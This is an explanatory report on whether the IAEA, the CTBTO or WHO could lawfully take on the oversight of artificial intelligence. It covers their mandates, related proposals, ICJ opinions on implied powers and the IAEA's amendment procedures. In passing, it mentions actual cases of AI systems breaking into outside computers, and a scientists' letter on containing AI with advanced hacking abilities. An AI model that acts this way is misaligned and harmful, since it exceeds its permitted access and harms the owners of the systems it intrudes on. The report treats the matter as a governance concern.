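# Extending the Mandates of the IAEA, CTBTO or WHO to Cover Artificial Intelligence

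## The three bodies and what covering AI could mean

An international organisation has only the tasks and powers that states give it, mostly through its founding treaty. These make up its mandate. Governments that want international oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) could create a new agency by treaty, or they could extend the mandate of a body that already has staff, a budget and members. Three candidates, all set up between 1948 and 1996, are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not end up in weapons; the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors the globe for nuclear explosions; and the World Health Organization (WHO), which, among much else, runs an alert system for disease outbreaks.

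### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The IAEA grew out of US President Dwight Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, which proposed an international agency for the civilian use of nuclear energy. Governments agreed on its founding treaty, the Statute, in October 1956, and the agency opened in Vienna the following year. Article II of the Statute tells the agency to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military ends. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five sets of security agreements in search of lessons for AI. It treats the first task as part of what makes the second possible, because help with peaceful uses gives states a reason to take part.

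Two organs govern the agency. All members sit in the General Conference, which meets every year, gives each state one vote, approves the budget and admits new members. The Board of Governors, with 35 states, oversees the agency's work between those meetings. The outgoing Board designates 13 states with advanced nuclear technology to sit on the next Board, and the General Conference elects the other 22 to balance regional representation. The Board takes most decisions by simple majority, and no state has a veto. The Director General, currently Rafael Grossi, heads the staff and answers to the Board.

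Much of the IAEA's daily work is safeguards, which check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, and many states have since agreed to wider access under the Additional Protocol. The IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states in 2024. In 2025, inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to Grossi in News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The agency also writes safety standards, trains scientists and helps members set up civilian nuclear projects.

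### Referral to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the Statute sets out what happens when a state breaks its safeguards agreement. Inspectors report the non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach at once and must report the matter to all members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If the state still does not comply, the Board can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for its materials and equipment back. If the Board recommends it, the General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. The agency can go no further, and sanctions and military action are matters for the Security Council.

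Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, finds it surprising that a term as important as "non-compliance" has no agreed definition. He reads it as a material breach that defeats the purpose of the agreement. Under the model text for NPT safeguards agreements, the Board may report a state when the agency cannot verify that no diversion has taken place, even without proof that the state has built a bomb. Carlson argues that the negotiators wanted a standard of proof that inspectors could meet in practice, since inspectors are unlikely ever to find an actual weapon. A state can therefore be reported to the Security Council for withholding information from inspectors.

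Carlson counts six states that the agency had reported by 2022: Iraq (the finding dates from 1991), Romania (1992), North Korea (1993), Libya (2004), Iran (2006) and Syria (2011). Iran has since been reported a second time, and the two rounds went very differently. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council responded to the 2006 report by ordering Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, and when Iran refused, it imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions. A 2015 agreement suspended those sanctions, but they came back into force in 2025.

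The second round began on 12 June 2025, when the Board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to cooperate over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. DW reported that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Reporting Iran to the Security Council took another resolution, which the Board did not pass until 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against.

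Russia and China, as permanent members of the Security Council, each have a veto there. Eight days after the Board's vote they used it to end the mandate of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the Council's 15 members wanted to keep it (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*). In late October the two voted against the agenda of a Council meeting on Iran. That vote was procedural, so no veto applied and the meeting went ahead, with Grossi asking Iran once more for access. In mid-November the agency still could not enter Iran's key nuclear sites, and it reported that it was unable to rule out diversion (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The war accounts for part of this, so the referral procedure is not the only cause. Still, although the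 IAEA can make findings that great powers oppose, it needs their support for those findings to have consequences.

### The test-ban organisation

The CTBTO does not yet formally exist, because its treaty has not entered into force. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, but it takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. These states took part in the final stage of the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. By August 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025), 178 states had ratified the treaty, including only 35 of the 44. Until the other nine ratify, decisions rest with a Preparatory Commission of all 187 signatories, set up in November 1996. Its secretariat has 340 staff and a 2025 budget of about $139 million.

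That work is already close to what the treaty foresees at its entry into force. Of the 321 planned monitoring stations, which detect seismic waves, sound and radioactive traces, 301 were ready by mid-2025, and the Commission had certified 292 of those. The stations send about 14 terabytes of data a year to a centre in Vienna, where staff process it and pass it on to member states.

If a state tested a nuclear weapon tomorrow, the test would show up in the Commission's data if the explosion was large enough, but the Commission could then do very little. It cannot send inspectors, because states can request an on-site inspection only once the treaty is in force. The secretariat supplies data and analysis but leaves governments to judge whether a violation has occurred. This is an odd but useful precedent for AI, because states have spent more than $3 billion on the CTBTO since 1997, mostly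 on verification, for a treaty that does not yet bind them.

### The World Health Organization

WHO is the oldest of the three bodies and has the broadest purpose. Its constitution, which took effect in 1948, sets the goal of the highest attainable level of health for all peoples. The World Health Assembly, in which every member state has one vote, meets yearly, sets policy, approves the budget and appoints the Director-General. WHO staff track outbreaks, publish guidance, advise health ministries and help countries build up their laboratories and disease surveillance.

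WHO's firmest rules are the International Health Regulations (IHR), which bind 196 countries. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations* overview, states must notify WHO of health events that could spread across borders and respond when WHO asks about events it has learned of from unofficial sources. WHO must run a global early-warning system and coordinate the international response. It also decides, with advice from outside experts, whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern, and if so, it recommends measures to governments.

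The measures are recommendations, and the IHR contain no penalties for a state that hides an outbreak. WHO has no duty to report violators to the Security Council, as the IAEA does. It relies on persuasion, on outside information it can present to a government, and on the damage to a state's reputation when a hidden outbreak is discovered.

### Three senses of "covering AI"

A proposal that one of these bodies should cover AI can mean three different things. The first is that the body uses AI as a tool in its own work. The IAEA, for example, is developing AI applications for safeguards and for analyzing reactor designs. Members may argue about cost or reliability, but this use of AI does not change the body's mandate.

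In the second sense, the body governs AI within its own field. WHO has issued guidance on the ethics and governance of AI in health care, and the IAEA could issue similar guidance on AI in nuclear plant control rooms. The purpose is still health or nuclear safety, and AI is one of many technologies that affect it.

The third sense is the governance of AI itself, whatever people use it for. For example, states could agree to limit the compute (the specialised chips and data centres behind AI models) used to train any single model, and send IAEA inspectors into data centres to check. None of the three bodies does this today. The IAEA Statute refers to safeguards on activities "in the field of atomic energy", which does not include training a language model. The dispute over extending mandates is mainly about this third sense, because only here would a body take on a subject that its members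 did not create it to handle.

The line between the second and third senses is less clear for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks that their developers never singled out. The same model may give medical advice, write software and explain how a pathogen spreads. WHO can reasonably claim an interest in the medical advice, but if it set conditions on how developers train the model, it would in effect govern everything else the model does too.

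### What an AI body would do

Proposals for international AI governance differ in scale, but the same functions recur. Wasil and colleagues, summarising earlier work, mention consensus-building, standards, monitoring of compliance, detection of unauthorised AI development, emergency response and the sharing of benefits. The table sorts these ideas into six functions and lists the closest existing activity of one of the three bodies for each.

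| Function | What it would mean for AI | Closest existing work |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Experts review the evidence on what AI systems can do and what risks they carry, and publish a shared account | WHO's risk assessments; the CTBTO's analysis of monitoring data |
| Safety standards | Common requirements for building, testing and running AI systems | IAEA nuclear safety standards |
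| Verification | Independent checks that states and companies keep to agreed limits | IAEA safeguards; CTBTO monitoring |
| Incident reporting and alerts | A channel for reporting serious failures or misuse, and for warning other states | WHO, under the IHR |
| Sharing of benefits | Access to AI tools, training and compute for states that lack them | IAEA help with peaceful nuclear uses; CTBTO data and training |
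| Convening states in a crisis | Bringing governments together fast to agree on a response | WHO's coordination of outbreak response; special sessions of the IAEA's General Conference |

The IAEA appears in four rows and WHO in three, which partly explains why "an IAEA for AI" is a common shorthand. The phrase is imprecise, though, because someone who wants quick warnings about AI incidents is asking for something closer to WHO's work. A government choosing a host (an existing body that would itself take on AI functions) first has to decide which of the six functions it cares about.

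Several matches are weaker than they look in the table. IAEA safety standards apply automatically to the agency's own operations and to projects it assists, but elsewhere only if a state asks for them. An AI body with the same powers could write standards that the leading developers were free to ignore. The bodies also assess events differently: WHO decides whether an outbreak is an international emergency, while the CTBTO's staff leave governments to judge whether a suspicious tremor was a nuclear test. States that asked for "scientific assessment" of a dangerous AI model would have to choose whether the AI body or governments made the final judgment, and leaving it to governments is much easier to agree on.

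The table has no row for enforcement because none of the three bodies has much enforcement power. Even the IAEA must refer its hardest cases to the Security Council. This would be a problem for AI because the United States and China, home to the most advanced AI developers, are permanent members, and either could veto any measure against itself. Referral might still work against a smaller state that broke an AI agreement, if no permanent member protected it.

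## Proposals to use existing bodies, and the argument behind them

### Host and model

Most people who call for an "IAEA for AI" want governments to found a new agency modelled on the IAEA, with common standards, inspections, and help for states that accept oversight. Few want the IAEA's members to extend its own mandate to AI, so that its Board in Vienna would oversee checks on data centres as well as reactors.

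Modelling an AI body on the IAEA and giving the IAEA itself responsibility for AI share a slogan, but an argument for one does little to support the other. A body modelled on the IAEA can keep the parts that suit AI and drop the rest, while extending the IAEA's mandate means taking the organisation as it stands, including the dependence on the Security Council that has left the Iran case stuck.

The slogan "IAEA for AI" spread in 2023. An essay from CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade, lists OpenAI head Sam Altman and the AI ethics experts Gary Marcus and Rumman Chowdhury among its supporters, and several nuclear specialists among its critics. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and cites ten that discuss the IAEA as a model. Most of these also stress how poorly the model fits: the IAEA has had trouble with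 enforcement, software is harder to track than uranium, and private companies play a much larger part in AI than they did in early nuclear technology. Many authors conclude that governments should not copy any single institution.

Searches found no proposal to make the IAEA itself the host. None of the proposals below would make the CTBTO or WHO the host either, but the searches did not look for those two by name, so such a proposal may exist. Hatz's review cannot confirm that there are none, because she left out works that argue for extending existing agreements to cover particular uses of AI.

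### Proposals that start from existing bodies

The fullest case for using existing institutions is *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* by Ryan Nabil, a policy analyst at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation in Washington. He urges the UN to start AI initiatives inside its existing agencies instead of founding a global AI agency without a specific mandate. He argues that autonomous weapons, facial recognition and poor countries' access to AI are problems of arms control, human rights and development respectively, and that they call for different rules and experts.

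Nabil also doubts that states could agree on what a single agency should prevent. Governments that disagree on much else tend to agree that the spread of nuclear weapons is harmful, but long-term AI risk remains in dispute. In 2023, India and Russia voted against even a non-binding UN resolution on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. Nabil therefore expects more from voluntary frameworks and civilian subjects. Among UN agencies, he singles out the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for a larger role, saying it could do more on technical standards for AI.

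This reasoning supports WHO's guidance on AI in health care much better than it would support IAEA inspections of data centres. Under Nabil's plan, each agency would deal with AI in its own field, and nobody would oversee general-purpose models as such. He accepts that gap for now. New institutions may be needed in the long run, but he thinks it is too early to design one while experts still disagree about the long-term risks.

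Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis (2023) come closer to naming a host for AI as a whole. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for the London think tank Chatham House, they reject the IAEA even as a model. Nuclear weapons require special materials that leave measurable traces, whereas AI is mostly software, which people can copy and put to almost any use. They would prefer an agency that gathers evidence for governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. It could be a new body or an enlarged ITU. They like the ITU's structure because it combines standards with regulations that states revise at regular conferences, which would suit a technology that changes quickly.

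An enlarged ITU would be a full host, but Afina and Lewis want it to assess evidence, support negotiations and carry out research, not to verify anything. Their case also relied on their view in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific proof of catastrophic risk from AI. Three years later, no catastrophe had occurred, but governments could point to actual cases of AI systems breaking into outside computers.

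Gabriel Accascina, a former official of the UN Development Programme, came closest to proposing a host for verification work. Writing in July 2026 for PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, he complained that the UN deals with the effects of AI but has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. He proposed a small standing unit to evaluate AI models, which the UN could assemble from existing assets such as its International Computing Centre. Leading AI companies already let British and American government institutes test their models under voluntary agreements. Accascina would invite the companies to extend those agreements to the UN unit, so that other states received the same assurance. His plan would reuse the UN's equipment and people. It cites the IAEA only as a precedent and would not change that agency's mandate.

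### Proposals for a new agency

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, wants a new agency but does not think that governments must found it in one stroke. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketches an International AI Agency that would emerge in five phases:

1. National AI safety institutes run the first evaluations of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time.
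2. The institutes build up their existing international network.
3. Governments work out safeguards at the series of AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor whether states comply with those safeguards.
5. It tries out audits and inspections of data centres.

States would have a material reason to take part, because under a parallel Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced AI chips. The scheme depends on AI progress continuing to require enormous amounts of compute, and Belfield says it would be much less compelling if that changed.

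The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence, offers a draft treaty that would create an International Superintelligence Agency at once. The five permanent members of the Security Council would sit on its 15-seat Executive Council, but each would have one vote, like the other members, and a majority could approve a surprise inspection. If delay posed a security risk, the Director-General could change the treaty's compute thresholds immediately, but the changes would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved them.

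In a footnote, the drafters explain why they did not give these tasks to an existing agency. The IAEA had existed for more than a decade when states concluded the NPT, so the treaty could designate it. The drafters write that no such body exists for AI, so their treaty has to create one. They do not discuss whether the IAEA's members could widen its mandate instead. Still, the NPT is the best historical precedent for the host approach, since in 1968 states gave a major new task to an existing organisation.

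Some of the IAEA's weaknesses would matter under any of these plans. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, Wasil (2024) values the agency's inspections and its emergency centre, which passes information between states in a nuclear accident, but points out that international agreements last only as long as powerful states support them. The United States badly weakened the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran by leaving it in 2018 and reimposing sanctions. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects under the 1997 chemical weapons ban, suspended Syria's privileges in 2021, but stronger action failed in the Security Council, where Syria had Russia's backing.

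Wasil was warning people who would copy the IAEA, but the warning applies more strongly to anyone who would use the IAEA itself. The designers of a new agency can try different rules, such as the thirty-day power in the draft superintelligence treaty. An IAEA with AI duties would keep its present procedures unless its members also agreed to change them.

### The appeals of 2026

The most prominent recent appeal is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Alexander Stubb launched on 21 September with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. According to Asianet Newsable (2026), it asks UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms" and also to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. That sentence does not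 name any existing mechanism or say which course comes first. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA.

Vague wording probably made the Call easier to sign. It launched with the support of 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the Finnish presidency's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). None of the Security Council's five permanent members was among them. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France were absent, and Russia is not on Asianet Newsable's list of endorsers. The Call is not binding, and any institution would still have to be negotiated from the start.

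Three weeks later, on 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter with a narrower request. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters story, they want an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities and to keep a registry of serious security incidents. They also want developers to keep frontier models cut off from outside networks at first. The Reuters account mentions no existing organisation for the job, but an incident registry is one of the easier tasks to imagine giving to one, because it resembles the disease outbreak notifications WHO already receives.

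Rafael Grossi, who would have to run the work if the IAEA became the host, said in July 2026 that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He thought it almost impossible to cover what happens in Russia, China and the United States together. The Russian state agency RIA Novosti reported his remarks under the headline *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), or "Grossi came out against global control of artificial intelligence", which is stronger than the words it quotes. Grossi favoured a practical approach with some common criteria, and said it was important to work with the leading companies to obtain minimum guarantees, as the IAEA works with Rosatom. Rosatom is Russia's state nuclear corporation, however, and most leading American AI developers are private.

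In the quoted remarks, Grossi does not say whether the IAEA should take on AI, and its members would decide that in any case. But an organisation rarely gains a large new task while its head doubts that anyone can do it.

### The case for a host

Since none of these people argues for giving AI to the IAEA, the CTBTO or WHO, the argument for doing so has to come from pieces of their proposals and from the general advantages of a working institution. It has four premises:

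1. Existing bodies already have members, legal standing and staff.
2. Founding a new body takes too long.
3. Existing bodies already perform the functions that AI oversight requires.
4. States accept the growth of a body they know more readily than the creation of a new one.

If all four hold, extending a mandate is cheaper, faster and easier to agree on than writing a new treaty. The host's ability to do the work matters more than a quick start or a large membership, because a host without that ability would be useless, whereas one that started slowly could still be useful.

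### Members, legal standing and staff

The first premise accurately describes the three bodies. The IAEA had 178 members in 2024, according to Wasil and colleagues. Cliffipedia's *International Atomic Energy Agency*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, lists 180 members and gives a staff of 2,556 for 2022. The agency is autonomous within the UN system. The United States and China are both members, whereas the Finnish and Norwegian appeal did not have the support of both countries.

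Much less of this would carry over to AI. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) traces the IAEA's legitimacy to its treaty authority, its near-universal membership and a bargain in which states accept safeguards in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. No state has yet struck that bargain over AI models, and the IAEA has no stock of AI chips to offer in return. Even in the nuclear field, states control exports themselves, through arrangements such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that controls on compute would likewise depend on governments acting together outside the oversight body's mandate. The states that make the chips would therefore still control the incentive Belfield relies on, whichever agency did the inspecting.

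Another difficulty is that the staff specialize in other fields. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists work such as a publication on AI for medical physicists and partnerships with two American universities, one on fusion and one on nuclear power. Members could ask the agency to hire people who understand how large models are trained, but it would struggle to pay them enough. Uppsala University (2026) puts the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The Uppsala brief concludes that an AI treaty needs a purpose-built inspectorate.

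The pay gap is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks, because a new agency would recruit from the same market and would do better only if its members agreed to pay far more than international organisations normally do. An existing body would at least bring working routines that take years to establish. For example, the IAEA keeps states' declarations confidential, and Krawec (2026) suggests in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* that a similar promise could make AI developers more willing to report their hardware.

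The agency could use its existing administrative structure from the first day, but it would have no legal authority to check AI, because its members have never agreed to that. Most of the relevant expertise would also have to come from outside.

### How long it takes to found an agency

The IAEA's own history is the obvious test of the claim that new bodies take too long.

| Date | Step | Time since the speech |
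|---|---|---|
| December 1953 | Eisenhower proposes the agency | – |
| October 1956 | Governments agree on the Statute | Almost 3 years |
| July 1957 | The agency comes into being | About 3½ years |
| 1968 | The NPT obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards | About 15 years |
| 1997 | A model Additional Protocol offers the agency wider access | About 43 years |

Accascina finds it encouraging that the IAEA was created in three and a half years. In 1953, two rival powers held most of the world's nuclear capability and an arrangement between them looked politically impossible, yet by 1957 the agency existed. Belfield writes that the international regime for nuclear energy took decades. Both are right, because Belfield is counting the time it took to develop a system of rules that states obey, not just to create an organisation.

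Counting from 1953 also makes the IAEA's creation look faster than it was. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the UN, under which an international body would have held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, which some scholars in Hatz's review attribute to a suspicion that the plan would lock in American dominance. Counting from 1946, the IAEA took 11 years to establish, even with the memory of Hiroshima to motivate its founders. Wasil points out that experts still debate whether, when and how advanced AI might cause comparable harm, so an AI agency could well take longer.

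The Uppsala brief estimates that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so even if a new agency opened in three and a half years, roughly two to seven cycles would pass first.

But using an existing body would save only the shorter part of the wait. After the IAEA opened, states took another 11 years to conclude the NPT, which made safeguards a general obligation. The NPT's negotiators didn't have to design an agency, but they still had to settle who would accept inspections and on what terms. Negotiators of a treaty on compute would face the same work whether they named the IAEA or a new agency.

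New bodies can also start work before their treaties take effect, as the CTBTO's Preparatory Commission has done since 1996. Accascina notes that British and American institutes already test frontier models without any treaty. These arrangements are weaker than inspection rights, since the CTBTO cannot send inspectors and companies can withdraw from voluntary testing. But they show that there are options besides using an existing agency now or waiting many years for a new one.

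The argument that using an existing body would be faster is therefore strongest for tasks that members could assign to it without negotiating a new treaty, such as setting technical standards, providing training or keeping a voluntary register of incidents. It is much weaker for compulsory inspections of data centres.

### Evidence for the other two premises

Whether the three bodies already perform the needed functions is partly a technical question, which similarities on paper cannot settle. The UN's scientific advisers argue in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that inspectors could track compute because it is physical and comes in large, visible concentrations. Good evidence would come from trials at real data centres in which inspectors compared an operator's declared chips and training runs with what they found, and recorded how often they missed a deliberate discrepancy. Krawec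 rates mandatory hardware inventories as hard to introduce soon because no central body has the power to demand them. Extending the IAEA's mandate would provide a central body, but its power to demand inventories would still depend on its members.

Incident reporting depends on whether governments could agree on which AI failures they must report, and whether they would then report them. WHO's experience can help with drafting the rules, but AI failures may be harder for outsiders to detect than outbreaks. Doctors outside the government may notice patients in an outbreak, while only the company may know about an AI failure in its own laboratory.

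The claim that states would rather expand existing bodies than create new ones needs historical evidence. Cases in which members let a mandate expand are useful only if it is clear whether the members voted for the change, how many stayed outside the new rules, who paid, and how long it took. Looking only at successful expansions would also skew the picture, because proposals that members rejected attract less attention.

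In some prominent cases, states have created a new body instead of using an existing one. When they banned chemical weapons, they founded the OPCW, although the IAEA had decades of experience with inspections. When they banned nuclear tests in 1996, they set up a separate organisation, the CTBTO, in Vienna, where the IAEA already had its headquarters, although the task was entirely nuclear.

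## What a mandate is and how it can lawfully grow

A government that wanted the IAEA to inspect data centres would need a lawful way to give it that task. States may do anything that international law does not forbid, but the organisations they create must keep to the powers and purposes their founders gave them. Lawyers call this the principle of speciality. It leaves some room for acts that the founding treaty does not list, because no treaty lists everything an organisation will need to do. Two advisory opinions by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, show roughly how much room there is. Advisory opinions are not binding, but governments and the legal offices of international organisations generally treat them as reliable statements of the law.

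### Implied powers

In September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. Other people working for the UN had also been attacked, and that December the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could bring a claim against a government responsible for such an injury. It asked separately about damage to the UN itself and damage to the victim or the victim's family. The UN's founding treaty, the Charter, has no provision on either kind of claim.

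In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the ICJ first asked whether the UN could hold legal rights of its own. It noted that the UN's members had given it organs and special tasks, promised to assist it, and agreed to carry out Security Council decisions. The UN could not perform these tasks if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together whenever a state wronged it. The Court concluded that the members must therefore have given the UN the capacity to bring claims, and held unanimously that it could claim for damage to itself.

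The UN's right to claim for the victim was harder to justify, because by long custom only a person's own state brings such a claim. The Court reasoned that the UN has to send agents into dangerous places, and that their own governments may be unable or unwilling to protect them. Agents who relied on their governments would also lose the independence that the Charter requires of UN staff, and a stateless agent would have no protection. The Court concluded that an organisation has, besides its written powers, those it holds "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties". By 11 votes to 4, the judges found that these include the UN's power to claim on behalf of its agents.

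The American judge Green Hackworth dissented on the victim's claim. In *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth* (1949), he accepted that implied powers exist and that the UN could properly use them to claim for its own losses. But he held that an implied power must be necessary to use a power the treaty expressly grants. He saw no such necessity here, because states could still protect their own nationals and could agree to a convention if they wanted the UN to do it instead. He also pointed out that the founding treaties of many other agencies, including WHO, contain nearly the same clause on staff independence, so the majority's argument would give all of them the same power.

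Hackworth's stricter test would keep a mandate closer to its text, but the majority's test prevailed. In practice the two differ less than they seem to, because the majority also required a proposed task to be necessary, not just useful or suited to the organisation's skills.

### The question WHO could not ask

In May 1993, the World Health Assembly voted to ask the International Court of Justice (ICJ) whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO Constitution, given the effects on health and the environment. WHO's Legal Counsel had repeatedly warned the delegates that the organisation had no competence to ask. The ICJ agreed, and in *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) it declined to answer, by 11 votes to 3.

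A specialised agency such as WHO can obtain an opinion only on a legal question that arises "within the scope of [its] activities". The judges accepted that the question was a legal one, whatever the politics behind it. They found that it lay outside WHO's activities, for these reasons:

1. A founding treaty is a treaty, so the ordinary rules apply. Judges read its words in their context and in the light of its purpose, and give weight to later practice if that practice shows that the members agree on a reading.
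2. The WHO Constitution lists 22 functions. They allow WHO to deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons and to take preventive measures, but none of them concerns whether using a weapon is lawful.
3. Nuclear weapons have the same effects on health whether a state uses them legally or illegally. WHO can therefore do its work without an answer, so the power to ask is not a necessary implication of its purposes.
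4. The UN system divides the work. Specialised agencies have powers in their own sectors, while the use of force and disarmament belong to the UN itself.
5. WHO's earlier resolutions on nuclear war had dealt only with its effects on health. A single resolution that some members opposed could not establish a new practice.

Supporters of the request argued that the Assembly's vote settled the matter because it had been properly conducted. The Court rejected this argument, holding that even a majority vote that follows the proper procedure cannot give the organisation a power it lacks.

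All three dissenters thought their colleagues had misread the question. According to the ICJ's summary of the case, Judge Shahabuddeen understood WHO to be asking only whether a member would breach its obligations under the WHO Constitution, which was surely WHO's concern. Judge Koroma held that the question was about health effects, and that the agency responsible for the health of all peoples could ask about them. Judge Weeramantry objected to a strict division of responsibilities within the UN. He argued that prevention is part of any health authority's job, and that it was the only useful thing WHO could do because no health service could cope with a nuclear attack. In his view, WHO was as entitled to ask about the legality of nuclear weapons as about the legality of a drug that causes cancer.

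A supporter of a broad AI mandate would need Weeramantry's argument. Advanced AI could harm health and could help someone build a nuclear weapon, so both WHO and the IAEA have good reason to care about it. But in the majority's view, if an agency could take up a subject merely by showing that it affects the agency's objectives, the idea of a specialised agency would lose nearly all its meaning. On the same day, in *Legality of the threat or use of nuclear weapons* (1996), the Court accepted a very similar question from the General Assembly. The UN has powers of general scope, so it could take up the same subject.

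The principle of speciality applies to the IAEA, as it does to every international organisation. The Court's remarks about how the UN system divides its work do not apply directly, because the IAEA is not formally a specialised agency.

The 1996 opinion leaves mandates some room to grow. The judges quoted a ruling on the European Commission of the Danube, which held that an institution with a special purpose may use its functions "to their full extent" unless its statute restricts them. They also repeated that each organ must, at least at first, judge its own jurisdiction. The Court received the 1993 request because WHO itself submitted it. If members give an organisation a task that may exceed its mandate and nobody objects, no court need ever examine it, and after some years the practice may count as evidence of what the founding treaty means.

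### Six routes

Members can enlarge an organisation's work in at least six ways. These differ in how much consent they need and in whether they can change the organisation's purposes or only its activities within those purposes.

| Route | What it requires | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the founding treaty | At the IAEA, a two-thirds vote and then acceptance by two-thirds of all members | Every member | Changes to the size of the IAEA's Board |
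| A new treaty that assigns work to the body | Ratification by the states that join it, and a founding treaty that permits the work | Parties to the new treaty | The NPT |
| An optional protocol | The consent of each state | States that accept it | The Additional Protocol |
| Regulations under existing powers | At WHO, a vote of the Health Assembly on one of the subjects listed in its constitution | All members except those that opt out in time | The 2005 IHR |
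| A decision of the governing body | Usually a majority vote, on a matter within the founding treaty | Staff and budget, but with no new treaty duties for states | A new technical programme |
| A data-sharing arrangement | The members' approval and an agreement with those who receive the data | The body and the recipients | CTBTO data for tsunami warnings |

Only an amendment can openly change the organisation's purpose. The other five depend on powers it already has, although members often disagree about how far those powers reach.

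The fourth route reverses the normal rule that a state takes on a duty only by accepting it. Under Article 21 of the WHO Constitution, the Health Assembly can adopt regulations on five subjects: measures against the international spread of disease, the naming of diseases and causes of death, standards for diagnostic procedures, standards for medicines and similar products in international trade, and the advertising and labelling of those products. Under Article 22, these regulations bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation within a set period. The IAEA's governing bodies have no comparable power over member states.

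### Amending the IAEA Statute

Any member can propose an amendment to the IAEA Statute. The Director General must send the text to all members at least 90 days before the General Conference considers it, and the Board may submit observations. Two-thirds of the members present and voting must approve the amendment. Two-thirds of all members must then accept it through their own constitutional procedures, which in many countries means a vote in parliament.

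These rules give no state a veto. Once enough members have accepted an amendment, it applies to all of them, including those that voted against it. A member unwilling to accept it may leave the agency. In principle, then, a large majority could extend the Statute to AI over the objections of the United States or China, but either could then withdraw. It would owe the agency only its budget contribution for that year and whatever it had promised in agreements on agency projects. The agency would lose a major contributor to its nuclear work and would be left to inspect AI in countries with few advanced AI developers.

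The IAEA's record of amending its Statute is discouraging even for modest changes. According to a factsheet from the agency's legal office, members have amended the Statute three times. The amendments took effect in 1963, 1973 and 1989, and the IAEA's French edition of the Statute shows that all three changed Article VI, on the composition of the Board. Members have never amended Article II or Article III, which define what the agency is for and what it may do.

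A fourth amendment, which the General Conference approved on 1 October 1999, has still not entered into force. It would enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43. According to the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025), the Conference urged all members to accept it as soon as possible. Canada did so within a year, but Belgium took until 2022. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* lists acceptances by Burkina Faso, Turkmenistan, Honduras, Niger and Senegal between September 2024 and April 2026.

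The amendment is still not in force. The Board still had 35 members when the General Conference elected 11 states to it in September 2026, according to Kommersant's *МАГАТЭ выбрало 11 новых стран в Совет управляющих* (2026) ("IAEA elected 11 new countries to the Board of Governors"). The number of acceptances an amendment needs also rises as the agency grows. The same conference approved Timor-Leste as the future 182nd member, according to China's state broadcaster CCTV. An amendment needs 121 acceptances with 181 members and will need 122 once Timor-Leste joins.

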